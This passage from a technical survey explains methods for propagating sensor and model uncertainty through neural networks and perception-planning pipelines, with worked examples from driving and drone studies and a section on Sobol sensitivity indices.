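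*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust error bounds without waiting for errors to exceed them. A simulated car measures how fast other road users move sideways, and a generative model produces synthetic forecast errors for that condition. The car computes a conformal bound from these errors and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors. The bounds met the 90% coverage target in all ten shifted environments, including five that the generative model had not seen in training. Estimating the margin still requires some real data from the same or similar conditions. Computing a plan took about 42 ms without the synthetic errors and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them, while each simulation step lasted 125 ms.

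With bounds from a single fixed calibration, the car collided often when it planned once and followed that plan to the end. When it replanned at every step, it collided less often, even where the bounds' coverage had deteriorated.

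## Propagating both uncertainties through one network

With one distribution for the sensor error and another for the network's weights, an engineer can work out how much the network's command would vary for a given reading. This means approximating an integral over both distributions, which can take from two to several million passes through the network, and the methods that use few passes can be badly wrong. Nobody knows the true scene during operation, so engineers usually centre the distribution of readings on the one that arrived.

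A single unit is enough to compare the methods. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Suppose the input x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU(x) then has a mean of 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Its mean square is 0.5, half that of x, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

### Linearising the network

The cheapest method applies metrology's law of propagation to the network. It needs the Jacobian, a table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input value (J_z) or each weight (J_w). Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, give the covariance of the output as

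Σ_u = J_z Σ_z J_zᵀ + J_w Σ_w J_wᵀ + J_z C J_wᵀ + J_w Cᵀ J_zᵀ,

where Σ_z is the covariance of the sensor errors, Σ_w that of the weights, and C the covariance between the two. For a network with one output, such as a steering angle, a forward pass and a backward pass supply every slope. Training uses the same backward pass. The full Σ_w is too large to store for most networks, so engineers often keep only the variance of each weight.

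The last two terms are zero if the sensor and weight errors are independent. They matter when the same tilted camera also recorded the training images. In the lane example, the camera contributes a standard deviation of 0.16 m and the network 0.12 m, which combine to 0.2 m if the errors are independent. If the network has partly learned to compensate for the tilt, so that the two errors have a correlation of −0.5, the variance is 0.16² + 0.12² − 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.0208 m², and the standard deviation falls to 0.14 m.

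Linearising works well when the function is nearly straight over the range of likely input errors. It gives no usable answer for a ReLU whose input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, because the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Common software sets the slope there to 0, which gives an output variance of 0, while a slope of 1 would give a variance of 1. With either slope, the estimated mean is 0 instead of 0.399.

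The linearisation error can also grow without limit. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, use sin(x) as an example. With a mean input of 0, the true output variance never exceeds one half, but the linearised variance equals the input variance, which has no upper bound.

Adams and Venturi's networks have leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Such a network is exactly linear in its input as long as no unit's input changes sign, so linearising is exact for sensor errors too small to cause a sign change. It cannot be exact when weights in several layers are wrong at once, because those errors multiply each other and a linear formula leaves out the products. The paper's abstract nevertheless extends the claim of exactness to errors in the weights.

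### The unscented transform

The unscented transform estimates the mean and variance of the network's output without using slopes. For n input values with mean m and covariance P, the engineer runs the network at m and at the 2n points given by m plus or minus each column of the matrix square root √((n + κ)P). The parameter κ sets how far these points lie from m. The output at m gets a weight of κ/(n + κ), and every other output gets 1/(2(n + κ)). The estimates are the weighted mean and variance of these outputs.

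With one input and κ = 2, the points are 0 and ±√3, with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the ReLU, this gives a mean of 0.289 and a variance of 0.417, both rough but usable estimates. The method also works when the supplier keeps the software's inner workings secret.

The method needs more passes through the network as the number of inputs grows. The ten-number image summary in Arnez and colleagues' drone would need 21 passes, while a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels would need more than 600,000. Treating every weight as an input would be just as impractical, so engineers would combine the method with separate samples of the weights. The method can also miss changes in the output between the points it tests. In an example by Kuang and Lin, a sine wave crosses zero at all three points, so the method gives a variance of zero.

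### Moment matching, layer by layer

Moment matching carries a mean and a variance through the network one layer at a time. A unit that adds up its inputs with weights wᵢ and a constant b has the mean Σ wᵢμᵢ + b and, if the inputs are independent, the variance Σ wᵢ²vᵢ. A ReLU whose input is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ has

mean = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

mean square = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ),

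where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, these formulas give the exact values of 0.399 and 0.5. The engineer then treats the ReLU's output as normal, although it isn't, and moves on to the next layer. The version that also treats all units in a layer as independent is often called assumed density filtering. It takes one pass with roughly two or three times the usual work.

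Assuming that units are independent can make the estimated variance too low or too high. For example, suppose ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with a variance of 0.341, feed into a third unit. If that unit takes their difference, the result is x, which has a variance of 1, but adding the two variances as if the units were independent gives 0.68. If it takes their sum, the result is |x|, which has a variance of 0.36, but the method again gives 0.68. The errors arise because the method leaves out the units' covariance, which is −0.159 because one unit is always zero when the other is positive.

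| Method | Mean of ReLU(x) | Variance of ReLU(x) | Variance of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | Variance of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.399 | 0.341 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Linearising, slope at the corner set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscented transform, three points | 0.289 | 0.417 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Moment matching, independent units | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Moment matching with covariances | 0.399 | 0.341 | 1 | 0.36 |

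An engineer therefore can't assume that the estimated uncertainty is at least as large as the true uncertainty, and it can be much smaller. For example, if 100 units all respond to the same lane marking and the next layer averages their outputs, their errors don't cancel, but the method still divides the variance by 100.

Keeping the covariances avoids this problem. Kuang and Lin derived exact covariance formulas for ReLU and several other kinds of unit. For a normally distributed input, their method gives the exact mean and covariance of the output of any network with one hidden layer of such units. They tested 36 kinds of deeper network and measured each method's KL divergence from the normal distribution with the correct mean and covariance. At the largest input variance, the median divergence was about 340 times as large for linearising as for their method, and 33 and 2,000 times as large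 for two versions of the unscented transform.

For smooth units, which do not include ReLU, they also proved how fast the error shrinks when the input uncertainty is small. Halving the input's standard deviation divides their method's error by about 16 and the error of linearising by about 4.

This accuracy requires computing many more values, since a layer of 10,000 units has 10,000 variances but about 50 million distinct covariances. The formulas also don't cover attention, which most vision-language-action models rely on, and the researchers did not test large networks.

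Even with the right covariances, treating each layer's output as normal can assign a positive probability to impossible events. In another example by Kuang and Lin, a first unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a second unit switches on only when that output exceeds 3, so it never switches on. But a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the first unit's output exceeds 3 with a probability of 2.3%. If the second unit triggered emergency braking, the calculation would predict false alarms that could never occur.

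### Adding the model uncertainty

Moment matching is simplest with fixed weights. To include model uncertainty, the engineer repeats the calculation for T plausible settings of the weights, taken for example from an ensemble or from Monte Carlo dropout. Setting t gives an output mean μₜ and a variance vₜ due to sensor error. The mean square of the output for that setting is vₜ + μₜ². Averaging this over all settings and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the total variance:

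σ² = (1/T) Σ vₜ + (1/T) Σ (μₜ − μ̄)².

The first sum is the average propagated sensor variance, and the second is the variance of the means. An ensemble with variance outputs uses a formula of the same form, but its first term is noise that the networks learned to predict from training data.

Suppose three settings give steering angles of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 rad, with variances of 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0006. The average variance is 0.0005 and the variance of the means is 0.00027. The total is 0.00077, so the standard deviation is about 0.028 rad, and the sensor accounts for about two thirds of the variance. With so few settings, dividing the second sum by T makes the variance of the means too small on average. Dividing by T − 1 gives a total variance of 0.0009 and a standard deviation of 0.030 rad.

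The second term can also depend on the sensor noise. For example, if a ReLU receives an input of exactly 0 and its output is multiplied by a weight w, the result is 0 for every w. With Gaussian input noise of standard deviation 1, the mean result is 0.399w, so different values of w give different results. A noisy image can therefore increase the apparent model uncertainty even in a familiar scene.

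Around 2020, Loquercio and colleagues combined assumed density filtering with Monte Carlo dropout in this way. They tested it on a steering network trained on part of a dataset of about 70,000 images from a car. They assumed camera noise with a variance of 2 grey levels and switched on dropout only after training, at the rate that best fitted the errors. Three baselines used the same basic network:

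| Method | Steering error (root mean square) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout alone | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Propagated sensor noise alone | 0.10 | −0.89 |
| Dropout with a trained variance output | 0.11 | −1.1 |
| Propagated sensor noise and dropout | 0.09 | −1.0 |

The trained variance output gave the best uncertainty estimates but the least accurate steering. The combined method's uncertainty estimates were nearly as good, and it matched the lowest steering error without retraining the network. With 20 weight samples, it processed about 10 images a second.

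They also used the method to control a simulated quadrotor. A network predicted corrections to a model of the drone's flight, mainly for drag, and the controller ignored any correction whose uncertainty was more than five times the average. On a figure-of-eight course at up to 7 m/s, the tracking error was 0.255 when the controller used every correction and 0.234 when it ignored the uncertain ones. On a circle, the error fell only from 0.086 to 0.084. The experiment did not test a simpler rule for comparison, such as ignoring large corrections, so the improvement may not require an uncertainty estimate of this kind.

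*Uncertainty-aware deep learning for robot touch* (Floriano Vázquez and Lepora, 2021) used the same method to help a real robot arm trace the edges of objects with a tactile sensor. The robot used 13 weight samples and passed the total variance R to a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the previous estimate. If the previous estimate has variance P, the filter moves a fraction P/(P + R) of the way towards the new measurement, so uncertain measurements count for less. The average error around a disk was 0.14 mm, compared with 0.24 mm without a filter. However, a filter with one fixed variance would also have smoothed the path, and might have achieved much of the same gain. The robot's filter also could not remove the network's bias towards the middle of its range.

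The main limitation of Loquercio and colleagues' method is that it assumes fixed, independent noise for every pixel, whereas glare or a tilted camera affects many pixels together. Suppose a network averages 10,000 pixels, each with an error of standard deviation 2 grey levels. The average has a standard deviation of 0.02 grey levels if the errors are independent, but 2 if every pixel has the same error.

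The assumed size of the noise matters too. When the real variance was raised to 0.1 but the assumed variance stayed at 0.01, the log-likelihood, where higher is better, fell from 0.95 to 0.11. This score was still above all three baselines, but at a real variance of 0.05 two of the baselines did slightly better.

### Plain sampling

Monte Carlo sampling avoids assumptions about the shape of distributions inside the network. The engineer draws a sensor error and a set of weights, runs the network, records the output, and repeats N times. The sensor errors can have any distribution and any correlations, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of pixels.

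For roughly normal outputs, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2N), which is 7% with 100 runs and 1% with 5,000. Estimating a small probability p takes far more. For a relative error ε, the required number is

N ≈ (1 − p)/(pε²).

In the lane example, the chance of touching the truck is 1 in 10, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 900 runs. The chance of crossing the right-hand line on the open road is 1 in 100,000, and estimating it equally well takes about 10 million runs. At 10 ms per run, the first calculation takes 9 seconds and the second more than a day. If the weights come from an ensemble of five networks, extra runs improve only the estimate of sensor uncertainty, because model uncertainty is still estimated from five sets of weights.

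Spreading the samples evenly instead of at random reduces the computation a little. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) found that this "quasi-Monte Carlo" approach was up to about ten times as efficient as ordinary sampling in their tests. Their own method uses no samples. It extends moment matching by tracking cumulants, which include the mean and covariance as well as higher-order quantities that describe how a distribution departs from normal.

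The researchers compared their estimates of the average output with those from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of their method were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With eight hidden layers, the method was less efficient than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Plain sampling with that much computation would usually have found no such events. However, these networks had random weights, and the theoretical guarantees do not extend to trained ones. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, most of which the present software spends on other steps. An engineer with a trained steering network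 still needs sampling to estimate such probabilities.

### Networks applied repeatedly

Some networks produce a forecast by repeatedly predicting a system's next state from its current one. An error in the weights pushes the forecast the same way at every step, so errors in the forecast state become correlated with errors in the weights, even if the two were independent at the start.

Suppose such a network forecasts a car's sideways position, and an error in its weights adds the same unknown amount at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of the position is 100 mm. A calculation that ignores the correlation treats each step's error as new and gives √100 = 10 mm. Adams and Venturi keep track of it by updating the covariance C between state and weights at every step:

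Cₜ₊₁ = J_x Cₜ + J_w Σ_w,

where J_x contains the slopes with respect to the state. They then use C in the four-term formula above.

They tested this on a network with about 9,000 weights that imitates the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. With a single normal distribution, the variance was too large at first and then exploded after about 200 steps, so they used 1,000 particles instead, each with its own small normal distribution. Every 20 steps, they drew new particles from these distributions and reset the covariances to zero. The result closely matched a Monte Carlo run with 3,000 samples over a forecast of about 500 steps, and 100 particles did nearly as well.

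The tests do not show an advantage over plain sampling. The 500-step forecast took about 2 minutes with 100 particles and 20 minutes with 1,000. The paper gives no time for the Monte Carlo run, but 3,000 samples over 500 steps need about 14 billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. A second test, with 200 variables and about 300,000 weights, took 13 hours, and the covariances between state and weights alone needed 48 GB of memory. Leaving out those covariances saved the memory but made the method substantially underestimate the variance.

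Resetting the covariances also discards part of the persistent error. In the car example, a reset every 20 steps would give about 45 mm instead of 100 mm. This probably mattered less in the Lorenz test because chaos amplifies any small difference. The size of the weight errors was partly arbitrary, since the researchers took it from fluctuations late in training and multiplied it by 100 to make its effect visible.

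### Guaranteed bounds

Sampling's random error is easy to estimate, but the other methods described so far have no usable error bound for a particular trained network. Two recent methods provide such bounds, but they require so much computation that they are limited to small problems.

In *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) replace the input distribution with a finite set of points, each with a probability. They run every point through the function and bound the Wasserstein distance between the resulting output distribution and the true one. This distance is, roughly, how far probability has to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. If the function never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and the points are within a distance θ_d of the input distribution, the output distributions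 differ by at most Lθ_d. Sensor distributions are usually estimates, so the engineer may know the true one only to within a distance θ, in which case the bound becomes L(θ + θ_d).

The bounds can be loose. For a small network layer with three inputs, the bound on the distance after one step was 0.12, while the measured distance was about 0.012. The bounds also get worse quickly with more inputs. With 1,000 points, the bound for one simple type of function was 0.009 with one input and 0.21 with four.

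Converting the distance into a probability of failure loses further precision. If the two distributions are within W of each other (in the root-mean-square version that the researchers computed), then for any margin δ

P(true output > c) ≤ P(approximate output > c − δ) + W²/δ².

Suppose W is 0.01 m and the limit c on the lane error is 0.25 m. With a margin of 0.05 m, the last term is 0.04, so the bound cannot be below 4%, even if the true failure probability is. A wider margin would reduce this term but increase the first.

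Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, directly compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network's output is at most y, for every y. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. The method finds the part of each region where the output is at most y and adds up the probabilities of those parts. For networks with other kinds of unit, it builds one ReLU network whose output is always above the original's and another whose output is always below.

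On one medical dataset, the average gap between the two limits was 0.013. At some points, the limits were so narrow that even Monte Carlo estimates from 100 million samples fell outside them. These estimates were still far more precise than an engineer would need there, since the standard error of a probability with that many samples is at most 0.00005.

The test networks had at most a few dozen units per layer and between one and three uncertain inputs. The number of regions can grow as the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of 12 units, that is about 3 million regions with two inputs and about 10³² with ten. The method also requires an input distribution with finite limits, so normally distributed noise has to be truncated.

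Kofnov and colleagues keep the weights fixed. An engineer with an ensemble can compute the limits for each network and average them to get guaranteed limits for the whole ensemble. These limits do not account for plausible weights outside the ensemble.

### Checking against a large sampling run

For a camera network, a fast approximation is usually the practical choice during operation, and the engineer can check it offline against sampling. The check should include both ordinary images and difficult ones, such as those with fog, glare or a command close to a threshold. For each image, the engineer draws perhaps 10,000 combinations of sensor error and weights from the same distributions that the approximation uses, and runs the full network on each. This gives the standard deviation to within about 0.7%, and a probability of 1 in 10 to within 3%. For rarer events, the formula for N gives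 the number of runs needed.

The engineer then compares the mean, the standard deviation, and the probability of exceeding the limit that matters for the task. A histogram of the sampled commands also shows whether they form two separate groups.

If the results differ, the engineer can test the sensor part by repeating the run with the weights fixed and only the sensor error varying, and test the model part by fixing the reading and varying the weights. If the approximation's standard deviation is always about 30% too small, a correction factor may be enough. If it is accurate in clear weather but much too small in fog, the engineer needs a better method, such as one that keeps the covariances.

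This comparison tests only the propagation. If the real camera noise is twice the assumed noise, the two calculations can agree closely and both be wrong, and only a test against real errors will reveal the problem.

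## Propagating uncertainty through a chain of modules and ranking the sources

Uncertainty reaches the command only if every module in the chain can accept it and pass it on. How it is represented limits what later modules can do with it. Once it reaches the end of the chain, an engineer can work backwards to find which source contributed most to the spread of the result.

### What one module passes to the next

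Many modules output a single estimate. To pass on uncertainty, a module has to output one of four richer descriptions instead:

| Form | Example: sideways position of a gate | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 32 possible positions | Any shape, and any link between quantities | Rare cases that no sample happens to include |
| Mean and covariance | 2 m to the left, standard deviation 0.2 m | Centre, spread and correlation | Separate groups and long tails |
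| Mixture | Half the probability near 2 m left, half near 2 m right | Several groups, each with its own spread | Shapes that a few normal distributions fit badly |
| Set | Between 1.5 m and 2.5 m to the left | Limits that should contain the truth | How probable each value within the limits is |

Each module must pass on its uncertainty in a form the next module can use. Samples are the easiest form, because an engineer can run the next module once for each sample without changing it. If the engineer runs every sample through every plausible network, the number of runs multiplies at each module, so with ten options at each of three modules, the last module has to run 1,000 times. If the engineer instead draws one option at random from each module for each run of the whole chain, and runs the chain 100 times, each module runs only 100 times, however long the chain is.

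A module that receives a mean and covariance needs a rule for combining them, such as a Kalman filter, or one of the approximations for single networks. *SUPER-AD* (2025), a planning method for end-to-end driving, criticises the elliptical regions that this form produces as too rigid for real road scenes. A module that receives a set must find its worst output over every value in the set. If a position estimate is accurate to within 0.2 m and a map to within 0.1 m, their combined error is at most 0.3 m, even if the two errors have the same cause. But if three sets each contain the true value 95% of the time, all three are guaranteed to do so at once only 85% of the time.

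Suppose a racing drone sees two gates, one 2 m to its left and one 2 m to its right, and half of its plausible control networks steer towards each. The mean command is to fly between them. Passing on the standard deviation as well, about 2 m, lets the next module account for the uncertainty, but a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation still peaks straight ahead. A set from 2.2 m left to 2.2 m right also includes the space between the gates. Only samples or a mixture keep the two groups of commands separate. The drone must then choose one gate and keep to it, because choosing again at random for every image could also send it between the gates.

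Passing uncertainty to later modules can't restore information that an earlier module has lost. In the runway system that Deglurkar and colleagues analysed, even a tracker that used the detector's uncertainty could do little about wrong detections.

### Five drone pipelines

Arnez and colleagues presented an early test of propagation in 2022, using the drone whose perception network compresses each image into ten numbers. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each number, so it can supply one random sample or many. They compared five versions in simulation. In the fully Bayesian version, they also left dropout on in the perception network so that its 32 samples reflected the network's model uncertainty.

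Each track had eight gates in a circle of radius 8 m. At the low noise level, the researchers moved each gate up to 1 m inwards or outwards and raised it by up to 2 m. At the high level, the limits were 1.5 m and 3 m. Each average covers 18 flights, three on each of six tracks. A perfect flight would pass 32 gates.

| Samples from perception | Control | Gates passed, low noise | Gates passed, high noise | Calibration error |
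|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, with dropout | Five networks with variance outputs | 19.77 | 9.22 | 0.0070 |
| 32 | Five networks with variance outputs | 17.67 | 6.0 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | Five networks with variance outputs | 17.33 | 4.0 | 0.0014 |
| 32 | One network without a variance output | 8.33 | 5.0 | 0.0571 |
| 1 | One network with a variance output | 15.16 | 4.38 | 0.0005 |

The fully Bayesian version passed the most gates at both noise levels, but its lead is weak evidence for propagation. The researchers do not report the spread between flights, and they describe the difference as not significant. Dropout during training can also help a perception network handle new images, which might explain part of the gain. The second and third rows differ only in whether 32 samples or one are passed, which changed the result by a third of a gate at low noise and two gates at high noise. At low noise,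 the type of control network had a much larger effect.

Calibration predicted flying performance poorly. The fully Bayesian version had about five times the calibration error of the next best flyer, which the researchers attribute to its control networks receiving a wider spread of inputs than they had seen in training. The network in the last row had the lowest calibration error but came fourth at both noise levels. The researchers measured calibration on images from ordinary flights, whereas the displaced gates often left the drone with two gates in view, or none.

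For an image with two gates, the fully Bayesian version's sideways commands formed two peaks. When no gate was in view, its commands spread widely but tended towards moving right and turning clockwise, a bias learned from the training flights. In both cases, the software averaged the commands and sent only the mean to the drone, which discarded most of the information about uncertainty that the propagation had produced.

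A companion paper by Arnez, Radermacher and Espinoza (2022), *Quantifying and Using System Uncertainty in UAV Navigation*, changed the final step but kept the same networks. It picked the control network whose commands varied least across the samples it received, then used a peak of that network's distribution instead of the mean. The average number of gates rose from 19.77 to 28.88 at low noise and from 9.22 to 23.05 at high noise. However, the new rule also chose the slowest available peak and the lowest forward speed, which gives the drone more time to correct its course. The result shows that the last step can matter more than everything before it. Because the researchers did not test a slower version of the averaging rule, it does not show whether the gain came from avoiding the average or from flying slower.

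### From a forecast to a driving plan

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that forecast the movements of other road users. Trajectron++ receives each road user's past positions and movements. HAICU has the same basic design but also receives class probabilities, such as a 60% chance that an object is a cyclist and a 40% chance that it is a pedestrian. Both output a mixture of normal distributions, with one component for each way the traffic might develop.

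The planner converts each component into a region that the car must avoid. It first draws an ellipse that contains the other vehicle's centre with a chosen probability p, then enlarges it by the dimensions of both vehicles. For a position with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the ellipse is a circle of radius

r = σ √(−2 ln(1 − p)),

which is 2.45σ for p = 95%. If σ is 0.5 m and both vehicles are 1.8 m wide, the region extends 1.22 + 1.8 = 3.02 m to each side. A car in the middle of the next lane, 3.5 m away, can pass. Doubling the variance extends the region to 3.53 m, and the car has to wait or move over.

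The planner makes a separate plan for each component, but all the plans share their first command, so even an unlikely development can restrict what the car does next.

The researchers ran the planner in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, with other vehicles that reacted to the car. They added a third forecast that assumes every road user keeps its present velocity, with a fixed variance of 0.02 m². The closed-loop score combines safety, progress and comfort, and the ranges show one standard error:

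| Forecast | Score, planning 3 s ahead | Score, planning 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

At 8 seconds, the gap of 0.24 between the two networks is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But nuPlan has no class probabilities, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to propagate. Its advantage may come from having trained on class probabilities in another dataset, or from some other difference between the trained networks. On that other dataset, HAICU made better forecasts by most measures, but the researchers did not test driving there. Neither result shows that passing class uncertainty to the planner improves driving.

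HAICU's lead of 0.07 over the constant-velocity forecast is close to its standard error. The constant-velocity forecast's fixed variance adds a margin of only 0.35 m (at p = 95%), even for a vehicle's position 8 seconds ahead. At that range, its best forecasts were wrong by 9.1 m on average. The constant-velocity forecast still scored higher than Trajectron++. The car replans at every step, which probably corrects many bad long-range forecasts before they do harm.

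Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the predicted distribution matters more to this planner than the accuracy of its centre. HAICU fits this conclusion because its 8-second forecasts in nuPlan were the least accurate of the three but had the best negative log-likelihood. The constant-velocity forecast doesn't fit because its negative log-likelihood was 1,720, compared with 3.29 for Trajectron++. The ranking of the forecasts also depends on the measure of quality. At 3 seconds, constant velocity had the lowest calibration error (0.08) and HAICU the highest (0.19), but the order was reversed for likelihood.

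In a further test, the researchers multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner:

| Factor | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both networks' scores tended to fall as the covariances grew. The paper calls Trajectron++'s response erratic, which is true of its progress and comfort but not of its overall score. No scaling factor brought Trajectron++ close to HAICU. This supports the researchers' view that its regions were often in the wrong place, for example because it had missed a possible right turn, and resizing a misplaced region doesn't help. Standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.06, so neighbouring columns are hard to tell apart. Unscaled HAICU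 scored 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main comparison, a difference almost as large as its lead over constant velocity.

HAICU did best with its covariances cut to a third, which the researchers take as a sign that its forecasts were too cautious. The planner could also be the cause. If a car is at the very edge of the region and level with the other vehicle, the two collide only if that vehicle is at least 2.45 standard deviations closer than predicted. The chance of that is 0.7%, well below the 5% the planner is meant to allow, so the planner would keep the car too far away even with perfect covariances.

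A better forecast also helps only if the planner can use it. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave four learned planners the true future movements of other road users. On 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, the planners' scores changed by −4.2 to +1.4 points out of 100. On 80 harder scenes, all four did worse with perfect forecasts, two of them by more than 8 points. They may have learned to compensate for flaws in their usual forecasts, much as the drone's control networks had adapted to a narrower spread of inputs. Adding more candidate manoeuvres to a rule-based planner raised its score on the hard scenes from 42 to 64. The study used single forecasts without uncertainty, but its results suggest that many nuPlan scenes are too simple to show the benefit of better information.

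### First-order and total shares

An engineer with a limited budget wants to know whether a better camera or more training images would do more good. Variance-based sensitivity analysis answers this by dividing the variance of an output Y among the uncertain inputs X₁ to X_D. For each input there are two measures, called Sobol indices:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

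The first-order share Sᵢ is the fraction of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if the engineer learned the value of Xᵢ. The total share Tᵢ is the fraction that would remain, on average, if the engineer learned the values of all the other inputs. The two shares differ when Xᵢ interacts with other inputs, meaning that its effect depends on their values.

A small example is Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so Var(Y) = 3.

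With X₁ fixed, the average of Y over X₂ is X₁, because the other two terms average to zero. The variance of X₁ is 1, so the first-order share S₁ is 1/3.

To find the total share T₁, we hold X₂ fixed and write Y = X₂ + (1 + X₂)X₁. Only X₁ still varies, so the variance is (1 + X₂)². Its average over X₂ is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and dividing by the total variance of 3 gives T₁ = 2/3.

By symmetry, X₂ has the same shares. The first-order shares add up to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 comes from the product X₁X₂. The total shares add up to 4/3 because each counts the product's 1/3.

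The example also shows why it is risky to rank sources by switching them off one at a time. Fixing X₁ at 0 reduces the variance of Y from 3 to 1, but fixing it at 1 makes Y equal to 1 + 2X₂ and raises the variance to 4. The Sobol indices average over all possible values of X₁.

In the lane example, the camera's error has a variance of 0.0256 m² and the network's 0.0144 m². The variances add without interaction, so each source's two shares are equal, at 64% for the camera and 36% for the network. Halving the camera's standard deviation would reduce the total standard deviation from 0.20 m to 0.14 m, while halving the network's would reduce it to 0.17 m, so improving the camera is the better purchase if both improvements cost the same.

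### The ranking depends on the output

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging a driving system's perception uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan, not by its size. For example, a car may be unable to tell a litter bin from a postbox, but it would drive past either the same way.

Variance can mislead for a similar reason. In the earlier fog example, the lane error has a standard deviation of 0.15 m in clear weather and 0.6 m in fog, which is present 5% of the time. We can model this error with two inputs, the weather and a standard normal random number that the weather scales. The average error is zero in both kinds of weather, so the weather's first-order share of the variance is zero, but its total share is 24%. An engineer who looked only at first-order shares would ignore fog, which causes almost every crossing of the right-hand line.

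Now let Y be 1 if the car crosses that line and 0 otherwise. The weather's total share is 95% and the random number's is 93%, although their first-order shares are only 7% and 5%. A crossing needs both fog and an unusually large error, so removing either one would prevent nearly all crossings. It therefore makes sense for a safety assessment to calculate both first-order and total shares of the task cost or of failure. Estimating these shares for rare failures takes many runs. As a first step that takes less computation, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes plotting existing Monte Carlo runs against pairs of inputs and colouring each point by its risk.

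### Estimating the shares

The standard sampling scheme starts with two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input i, a further table Cᵢ is a copy of B with column i replaced by column i of A. The engineer runs the system on every row of every table.

Matching rows of A and Cᵢ have only Xᵢ in common, so any tendency for their outputs to rise and fall together comes from Xᵢ. Matching rows of B and Cᵢ differ only in Xᵢ. This gives the two numerators:

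Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ≈ (1/N) Σ y_A y_C − ȳ²,

E[Var(Y | all except Xᵢ)] ≈ (1/2N) Σ (y_B − y_C)²,

where ȳ is the mean output and y_C comes from table Cᵢ. The second formula, named after Jansen, was among the most accurate in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020).

With D inputs there are D + 2 tables, so the analysis requires N(D + 2) runs. Also measuring the interaction between every pair of inputs requires N(2D + 2) runs, according to the documentation of SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis. With six sources and N = 1,000, the basic scheme needs 8,000 runs, which take five and a half days at one minute each. SciPy, another Python library, can add confidence intervals by resampling the runs, without new simulations.

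An input can be a whole source of uncertainty, such as the choice of network from an ensemble or the noise in every image of a rollout, so D is the number of sources, not the number of pixels or weights. Each source needs its own random seed so that the simulator can repeat that source's values exactly. Any randomness that the engineer cannot repeat will appear in every difference y_B − y_C and inflate every total share.

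When each run is slow, engineers often replace the system with a fast approximation called a surrogate. Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, did this for simulated vehicles, including one that drives between rows of crops. Simulating 1,000 ten-second journeys took 19.5 hours, more than 99% of which was spent creating and processing camera images. They described the camera network's error by a mean and a covariance that depend on the vehicle's true position and heading, then fitted a polynomial to the whole vehicle. With suitable polynomials, each term's share of the variance can be calculated from the squared coefficients. In the example above, the terms X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂ each have a coefficient of 1, so each accounts for a third of the variance. Over five scenarios, the resulting indices had an average error of 0.0004 and a maximum error of 0.06. But the analysis was on average only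 1.4 times as fast as with the original simulation, partly because fitting the error model also required many images.

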